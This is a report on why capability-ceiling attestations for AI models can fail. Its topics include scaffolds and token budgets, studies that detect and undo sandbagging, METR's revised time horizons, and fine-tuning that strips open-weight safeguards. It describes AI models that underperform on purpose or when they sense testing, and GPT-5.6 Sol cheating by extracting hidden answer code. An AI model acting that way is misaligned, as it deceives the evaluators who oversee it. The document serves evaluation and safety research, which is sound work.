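|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
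| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The gains in software engineering were small partly because of where the comparison starts. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but most of that increase had already occurred by the top of the typical budget range. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within a very small budget.

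### Reading the curve at the point where testing stopped

An evaluator can't test every budget, but can report whether the score was still rising at the largest one. The same study measures this as

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the study describes a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth. All ten models it covered on AISI's narrow hacking tasks still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens.

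Suppose the hypothetical model M scored 37% with 25 million tokens and 40% with 50 million, a gain of about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 / 0.301). If this trend continued, M would need 5 billion tokens per attempt, 100 times as many, to gain the remaining 20 points and reach the threshold. If costs grew in proportion from AISI's average of $10, each attempt would cost about $1,000. A criminal group could afford many attempts at that price, though a hobbyist might not pay for them.

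This estimate is rough. AISI still considers it an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones, and *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that long sessions eventually bring smaller gains. As tokens become cheaper, almost anyone may be able to afford a budget that only a criminal group could afford at signing. An attestation should state its limit in tokens and attempts, because a limit in dollars would cover more computing as prices fell.

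### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, since 10 points on one may be worth more than 10 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) to match the improvement. They define it in four steps:

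1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts some solved examples into the prompt. Given such examples, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Adding the examples changed no weights, yet it improved the small model more than increasing its training compute about 26-fold (175 / 6.7) would have.

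Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, but some included fine-tuning, and those do not show what is possible with unchanged weights. The estimates came from other researchers' published results, which may have favoured tests that made a new technique look good. On other tests, few-shot prompting had a gain of only about 2.

An evaluator can use the unit only if they know how the test score rises with training compute. If M's score rose by 10 points with each tenfold increase, a 26-fold gain would add about 14 points and leave 6 points of its 20-point margin. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the capability level that would cause concern.

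The measure has not become the usual way to report such improvements. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they used data from newer models. ARC Prize, METR and AISI report their 2026 comparisons in points, hours or tokens, without converting them into training compute. Scaffolds also pose a problem in principle. A bare model can't run commands or browse the web however much it is trained, so no value of C′ would match the scaffolded version. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they had little data for this.

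### Which additions call for a re-test

An addition falls inside the tested configuration if it gives the model nothing beyond what the evaluator tried or explicitly covered. For example, if a user runs M in a listed scaffold with half the tested budget, the claim stands without further work.

An addition limits the attestation to the tested configuration when it lets the model do something the evaluator left out of testing. If a hospital connects M to its own database, for example, the ceiling claim gives the hospital no assurance about the combined system, but readers elsewhere can still rely on the claim.

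A re-test is necessary when an addition is widely available, bears on the skill in question and could plausibly add more than the margin. The claim about M in ordinary use should be suspended until the re-test is done. If the evaluator's scaffold discarded M's reasoning and the developer's API can now keep it, the ARC-AGI-3 results are reason enough to test again. A budget above the tested one is also reason to re-test if M's score was still rising steeply enough with budget to close the margin at a price likely misusers could pay. Re-testing with a new coding scaffold is less urgent if the evaluator's own was already strong and M's score had levelled off.

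The re-test can start with only the tasks that the model failed before. Suppose M solved 40 of 100 tasks and a new scaffold appears. The evaluator can run the 60 tasks that M failed and assume that it would still solve the other 40. If M solves 12 of the 60 with the new scaffold, its score is at most 52%, which is below the 60% threshold. If it solves 20 or more, the evaluator has to run the other 40 to find the true score. The evaluator should use the same number of attempts per task as before, since extra attempts would raise the score by themselves.

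### Changes that the developer never sees

Users make many of these additions themselves. A developer who serves a model through an API sees the requests and replies, but may not see the software that wrote the requests, the tools that act on the replies, or further attempts the user makes through other accounts. Users need no special skill to use extra tokens or the two settings that transformed the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor API traffic and restrict features or the frequency of access when they see a risky enhancement. This is easier for a search tool that the developer hosts than for one that runs on the customer's computer.

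A trigger that depends on the developer's report will therefore miss many of these changes. The evaluator has to allow for them before signing, by including in E what a competent customer could add alone. For M, that might be any scaffold public on the date of signing, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task. He can't test every public scaffold, so he would test the strongest few and rely on the margin for the rest. Scaffolds released later fall outside the claim, and somebody other than the developer has to watch for them. An attempt that uses 500 million tokens also falls outside it, and neither the evaluator nor the reader is likely to know how many users make such attempts.

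## What if the model stays the same but testers learn they underestimated it?

An attestation can fail even if neither the model nor the ways of using it have changed. Someone may find mistakes in the test, get better performance using methods the evaluator already had, or learn that the developer gave a false assurance. The original result can turn out to be far too low, though corrections have also lowered scores.

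### Experiments in which the researchers know the true score

Normally nobody knows how far a test result falls short of the best a model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding capabilities. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password is the true score, so they could check how much of it a tester would recover without the password.

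Fine-tuning on a single good example answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But when the examples came from a weak model, the score often stayed far below the true one, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for skills that exceed those of the people writing the examples. Reinforcement learning without good examples recovered most of the coding skill but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model found too few right answers for training to reward.

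*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods, including activation steering, which adds a fixed amount to the numbers (activations) a model computes as it processes text. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the earlier study found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

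Le and colleagues overturned part of that verdict. Their method sets the activation to a chosen value instead of nudging it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction (of length 1) along which the honest and underperforming states differ, and t is the value along v when the model answers honestly. The formula replaces the model's current value along v with t. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way to t and then rose sharply, so a smaller shift had almost no effect.

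On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models. In three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and only 44%. It failed on models with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the activations again at every step. The method also needs a few cases in which the model doesn't underperform, and an evaluator who doesn't know what triggers the underperformance may struggle to find them.

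An evaluator who left steering out of his tests in 2025 would have been following the best evidence available. He would probably have missed little if he had fine-tuned the model instead, but he could have missed a lot if he had relied on prompting. Le and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that it was being tested. It scored about 85% without that cue and 4% with it, a gap four times the 20-point margin of the hypothetical model M.

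### When testers don't know whether a model is hiding anything

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the more realistic case, in which the evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three didn't, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead investigators.

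A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were underperforming by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations. It classified only one correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three that weren't underperforming. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not underperformed deliberately, so a higher score did not prove that a model had. This hardly matters for a ceiling claim, because evaluators want the highest score they can get and needn't know why the first one was lower. But they do need permission to fine-tune the model and correct answers from the test itself, because training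 on examples from other tests, where the models had not underperformed, did not work.

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately built the underperformance into the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this developer-induced sandbagging and distinguishes it from model-initiated sandbagging, which emerges from what the model has learned. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose sandbagging is model-initiated. The researchers also chose how much performance to hide, so their results don't show how much an ordinary test underestimates a model. The results do show which methods can recover hidden performance, and a reader should trust a claim about a model's maximum capability less if the evaluator used only prompting.

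### The same models, measured again

A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-measured 14 models it had tested before.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (4 h 49 min) | 320 | +11% |
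| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could easily earn credit without doing the work. It says the tasks and chance account for most of the changes in the table.

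Suppose an evaluator had signed a statement that GPT-5's time horizon was under three hours, based on the old estimate of 138 minutes. The new estimate of 214 minutes would have contradicted the statement. But the 95% interval around the old estimate already reached 281 minutes, so he would not have signed if he had required the whole interval to be below the threshold. He could also have limited the claim to the old set of tasks, since METR says that the new set measures a slightly different quantity.

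In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its own analysis. It estimates the chance that a model completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The old calculation contained an extra term that penalised high values of β and so made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line later. Removing the term therefore cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

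*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's Joel Becker put the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 and a half hours and said that one task more or less might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours. The estimate is now 12 hours.

A model's estimated time horizon can even fall when the model does better. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had been flattening the fitted curve. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve reduced recent models' estimates by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR found that such choices generally keep the result inside its published interval, but that interval is wide, at 5 to 66 hours according to Lee.

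If testers lower their estimate of the model's capability, the estimate falls further below the attested ceiling, which strengthens the claim that the model stays under it. But the correction weakens any finding that the model can do tasks of a given length, which a customer may have been relying on.

### One set of runs, three results

A result can also depend on a scoring rule that few readers would notice. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts:

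| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If the threshold were 60 hours, Sol would be below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. The standard rule makes sense for measuring honest work, but it isn't cautious enough for a ceiling claim, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. An evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the task. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should assume that the model would have succeeded, which leaves no usable ceiling for Sol.

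METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so finding errors in those scores would weaken its conclusion more than changing its rule on cheating would.

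The rule mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting its cheating as success would have raised its time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR says would not have changed its conclusions. Leaving out seven faulty tasks gave a time horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this exclusion procedure "highly biased" because METR looked for faults only among the failed attempts. A fair check would also examine the successes, since some may be undeserved.

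### A test with errors in 42% of its problems

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath mathematics test. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

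After the fixes, scores rose but model rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's announcement. So the faulty version was still fairly good for comparing models, but not for showing that a model's ability was below a given level. If errors in 42% of a test's problems caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would score 58%, below M's 60% threshold. An evaluator could then truthfully report that every model had stayed below the threshold.

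Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, as they are in many dangerous capability tests, although FrontierMath is not one itself. Readers of an attestation therefore need to know whether the evaluator or an independent expert has checked the answer key, especially for questions that every model fails.

### When a developer's assurance proves false

Evaluators also rely on facts that only the developer knows. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR lists assurances from OpenAI that METR assumed to be true. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, the text the model writes before answering. If the second assurance were false, a chain of thought that showed no sign of sandbagging would be much weaker evidence that the model had tried its best.

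A developer can give such an assurance in good faith and still be wrong. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping the chain of thought out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, searched its past training runs, and found that some of the models grading attempts during reinforcement learning had seen the chain of thought, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review discusses GPT-5.4 models and does not mention GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it is not evidence that the assurance to METR was false.

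For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders had scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found that its measure of how easily people can monitor the chain of thought had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would have caused. The reviewer still sees perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned to leave out troubling thoughts, such as a wish for power.

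How much a false assurance matters depends on what the evaluator used it for. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, but Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought. Evaluators who list their assumptions, as METR did, let readers see which conclusions are in doubt when an assumption proves false. If an assurance about the chain of thought fails, the measured score still stands. But the claim about the model's capability ceiling should be suspended if the evaluator needed that assurance to rule out sandbagging.

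### Wrong from the start, or only from the discovery?

A ceiling claim can be false from the start even if the evaluator did everything anyone could reasonably have asked. The evaluator is to blame only if they were careless or kept quiet after learning the claim was false. If the threshold changes instead, the old claim can still be true of the old threshold.

| What comes to light | Was the claim false when signed? | Status | What the evaluator owes readers |
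|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the threshold by covered means | Yes | Void | Withdrawal, and a warning about decisions already based on the claim |
| Faults in the test, with no corrected score yet | Unknown | Suspended | An immediate warning, then the corrected score |
| An error in the analysis, with the corrected score still well below the threshold | No | Stands | The corrected score and the new margin |
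| A false assurance that the claim depends on | Unknown | Suspended | An account of which conclusions depended on it |
| Signs of deliberate underperformance | Unknown | Suspended | A re-test that includes fine-tuning |
| A lower threshold, which the old score reaches | No | Limited to the old threshold | A new comparison, usually without a new test |

When a claim was false from the start, readers may need to reconsider what they did before the discovery. A company that connected M to its laboratory in March because of the attestation has been exposed to the risk since March. If only the threshold has moved, the company's information in March was not false, and it only has to decide what to do from now on. The evaluator should therefore state the date of the discovery and whether the claim was already false when it signed. Financial auditors have similar duties when they discover facts after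 signing.

Epoch handled its correction well. It published a warning a month before corrected scores were ready, listed how many problems it had changed, and kept the old version available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also has a public log, but on 3 March METR wrote there only that it had corrected a mistake that "affected our measurements". The detailed explanation followed on 20 March. Someone relying on the old figure for Opus 4.6 would have needed to know the size and direction of the change at once.

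An evaluator can correct scoring and analysis from stored results, which is how METR produced three figures for Sol from one set of runs. But the evaluator needs the model to find out whether better elicitation would have raised the score. By January 2026, METR could no longer re-measure some older models because they had been withdrawn from public use. An evaluator should arrange to keep access to the model at least until the attestation expires.

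### Can't someone always imagine better elicitation?

Barnett and Thiergart's objection that evaluations can't set upper bounds on a model's capabilities applies here too, since there might always be a better prompt or training method that nobody has tried. Greenblatt and colleagues agree that it is hard to show a model lacks a capability.

The evaluator can instead claim that nobody could reach the threshold with a stated level of effort. For M, that might be a skilled team with 240 person-hours, permission to fine-tune, sixteen correct example answers and any method published before the date of signing. If another team later reaches 60% within those limits, the claim was false from the start and is void, but it stands if the team needs 10,000 examples. Readers can then judge whether the people they worry about could put in more effort than the evaluator did.

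Hours alone are a poor measure of testing effort. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, 160 person-hours of work without training achieved less than training on a single correct example. The evaluator therefore has to state what access he had and which methods he tried. He also needs evidence that the threshold was out of reach at that level of effort, since his failure to reach it could be due to bad luck or poor technique. One way to get this evidence is to test his methods on a password-locked version of the model, for which he knows the true score. If they can't recover a skill he hid himself, he has little basis for a claim about other skills that may be hidden.

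Stating a level of effort does not protect readers if someone later invents a method that takes little effort. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of examples to fit their direction. If someone used a new method like theirs to raise M to 60%, the evaluator should mark the claim as limited to the older methods.

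## What changes when outsiders can fine-tune the model or hold its weights?

Anyone who can train a model further can usually remove its refusals and may be able to teach it new skills. An attestation then has to cover every model that someone could make from the tested one with few resources. Outsiders can do this when the developer offers a fine-tuning service or publishes the weights, or when someone steals them. The developer can shut down a fine-tuning service but can't recall weights once other people have copies.

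### Every model within reach of the tested one

In the formula for the ceiling claim, e already included anything outsiders do to the weights before running them. It is clearer here to write that part separately:

S(w′, e) < T, for every w′ in R(w, B) and every e in E

R(w, B) is the set of weights that someone outside the company could produce from the tested weights w with a budget B of compute, training data and skill. If no outsider can train the model, the set contains only w.

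Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves as released. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, so B should be the budget of the most capable people who are likely to share their work, not that of an ordinary user.

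Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. This makes sense if the evaluator tested only the released version, since a lower threshold leaves room for what fine-tuning might add. If the evaluator already tested the model after worst-case fine-tuning, lowering the threshold for the same reason would count the gain twice. Some reduction might still be justified because the developer can't monitor how people use an open-weight model.

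### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

In 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data, and Meta had released its Llama models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that safety training restricted what people could get from a finished model but did not account for their ability to change it. They found that a small number of harmful training examples could undo the safety training, and that ordinary, harmless data also weakened it, though less.

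*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in newer measurements. The study scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully and convincingly helpful). Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The study used downloaded weights, but a company might use much the same harmless training through a service to teach a model about its products.

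A developer that runs the fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close a customer's account. These checks are imperfect, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem.

If the developer of a hypothetical model M opens a fine-tuning service after the test, M's attestation covers only the standard version. The evaluator can extend it to fine-tuned versions by fine-tuning M as a hostile customer would, within the service's limits, and testing the result. If the extended attestation relies on the developer's checks and someone gets past them, the evaluator should suspend it for fine-tuned versions. The developer can close the service until the evaluator has tested again, but once the weights are public, the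 developer can't stop outsiders from fine-tuning M.

### What is lost when the weights are released

Many of a hosted model's safeguards are software separate from the model. The developer may filter requests and replies, watch for misuse and ban customers. Casper and colleagues explain that people who have the weights can run the model without the filters, and that the developer can't see what they do with it. People have released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

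Modification can also undo refusals, even though they are part of the weights. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of modification. For each pairing, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 on the harm scale after at least one of the modifications. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

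They also applied seven published defences themselves, and none reliably withstood full-strength attacks. One ready-made defended model reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Defences sometimes worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. In the best case, the defence lowered the harm score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

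A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little unless the amount of fine-tuning is specified. It also matters who did the testing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, but the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps in other teams' tests. A step can use several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an evaluator still shouldn't rely on the inventor's figure alone.

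These scores mostly measure whether a model complies and how useful its answer looks. They invalidate a claim that relies on refusals, but they don't show that a small model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon.

Suppose M refused 25 of the 100 questions in its test and the evaluator counted the refusals as failures. M solved 40 of the 75 questions it attempted, or 53%. Removing the refusals could raise its score without teaching it anything new. If M did equally well on the other 25 questions, it would score 53%, and its margin below the 60% threshold would shrink from 20 points to 7. If it already knew all 25 answers, it would score 65%, above the threshold.

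### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

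Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This describes B in the notation above.

They trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They then trained it in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and in hacking, using practice challenges in a simulated computer environment. They left out AI self-improvement, the other risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the "High" level there and they thought a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

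The main comparison was between gpt-oss and o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, High means a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. The other comparisons were with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
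|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all of them |

Refusals can hide much of a model's capability. On the long-answer test, the release version scored about 0% because it refused every question, but after fine-tuning the model beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even with training data made for that purpose.

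Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

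OpenAI concluded from a study that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How strong was the evidence?

OpenAI argued that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, and that o3 was below High. The margins in biology were narrow. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had also begun to treat a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A modest improvement in fine-tuning might therefore have changed the conclusion.

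Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model for several reasons. Their specialist data was limited, they used simple scaffolds, and they did not try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. A better scaffold could help particularly with hacking, where general weaknesses had held the model back. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, which they say had similar capabilities to the released one.

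The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so the advantage of gpt-oss was probably smaller than it looked. This strengthens the claim that the release added little. But such a claim gives no protection against a series of releases that each add a little, which Wallace and colleagues warn could eventually add up to a dangerous level.

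METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside OpenAI. It received an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR assessed neither the model's overall capabilities nor whether OpenAI should release it. METR's statement is therefore evidence about the method, not a separate attestation of what gpt-oss can do.

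The review improved the study. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated scores and reran all the models on it. It also added the training data on faulty protocols. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3, which it describes as close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the other partly addressed.

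The remaining request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 in most of the published results, but not how far either model was below T. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

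### Can a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If a model never learned something, an outsider has to teach it, which should be harder than removing a refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts about potentially dangerous biology. They flagged these texts with a keyword list and, in one version, used a classifier to restore some that the list had wrongly flagged. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

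The researchers measured biology knowledge with relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. They first excluded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the original test, always picking the longest of the four choices scored 46%.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what earlier defences added after the main training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled the "circuit breakers" they used for comparison.

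The protection failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because a filtered model could still use information it had never learned. Adding circuit breakers blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with such a passage. An attestation based on missing knowledge should therefore specify whether the evaluator let the model search the web or consult documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could often find the same information with the search tool alone, in which case the model might add little.

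Their resistance figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the further training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can do that could probably continue. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000. An attestation should therefore state the data an attacker would need separately from the computing. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and stronger attacks might have recovered more.

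Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI filtered harmful biology texts out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with o4-mini. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter. A developer's statement that it filtered the data therefore cannot replace a test that tries to teach the model the missing subject.

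### If someone steals the weights

A thief also escapes the filters and monitoring, and can fine-tune the model without limits. Unlike a release, a theft may at first give the weights to only one group, but that group was capable enough to break into an AI company and may have a larger budget than the adversary OpenAI imagined. If the group sells or publishes its copy, the effect is the same as a release.

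A thief may have taken a different version of the model from the one the evaluator tested. Developers keep internal versions without refusals, such as the o3 version in the gpt-oss study, and a thief who stole one of these could misuse it without fine-tuning it first.

An evaluator has time to test before a planned release, but not before a theft, which the developer may not notice for months. An attestation for a hosted model should therefore state whether it assumes that the weights stay secret. If M's attestation assumes this, a theft voids it for the stolen copy, but a hospital that uses M through the developer's service can still rely on it.

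### Which claims survive a release?

A claim that depended on refusals, filters or monitoring is void for the released model, even if nobody has yet shown that M can reach 60%. The evaluator's evidence was about M with those protections in place, and people who download M don't have to use them. A claim that rests on worst-case fine-tuning can remain valid, but only for the effort and methods the evaluator tried.

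| What kept M below the threshold in the test | When a fine-tuning service opens | When M's weights are released |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Suspended for fine-tuned versions | Void |
| Filters or monitoring | Stands if they also cover fine-tuned versions | Void |
| Lack of skill, tested without refusals but also without further training | Suspended for fine-tuned versions | Suspended |
| Lack of skill, even after worst-case fine-tuning | Stands if the service allows no more than the evaluator tried | Limited to the tested budget and methods |
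| Filtered training data, tested with further training but without documents | Limited to use without documents | Limited to the tested budget and to use without documents |

Suppose the evaluator fine-tuned M with a $1 million computing budget and the best specialist data he could get, and M reached 52%. He could then attest, with a margin of 8 points, that nobody with the same means would get M to 60%. The attestation would not cover someone who spends $20 million.

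The claim will also cover a smaller share of real use as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. People also publish better data and modified models, which leave less work for everyone after them. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights, a case outside the threat model METR reviewed. Others can then get the new model's capabilities by downloading it.

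### A re-test after release cannot bring the weights back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had stopped distributing it, existing copies would have kept working.

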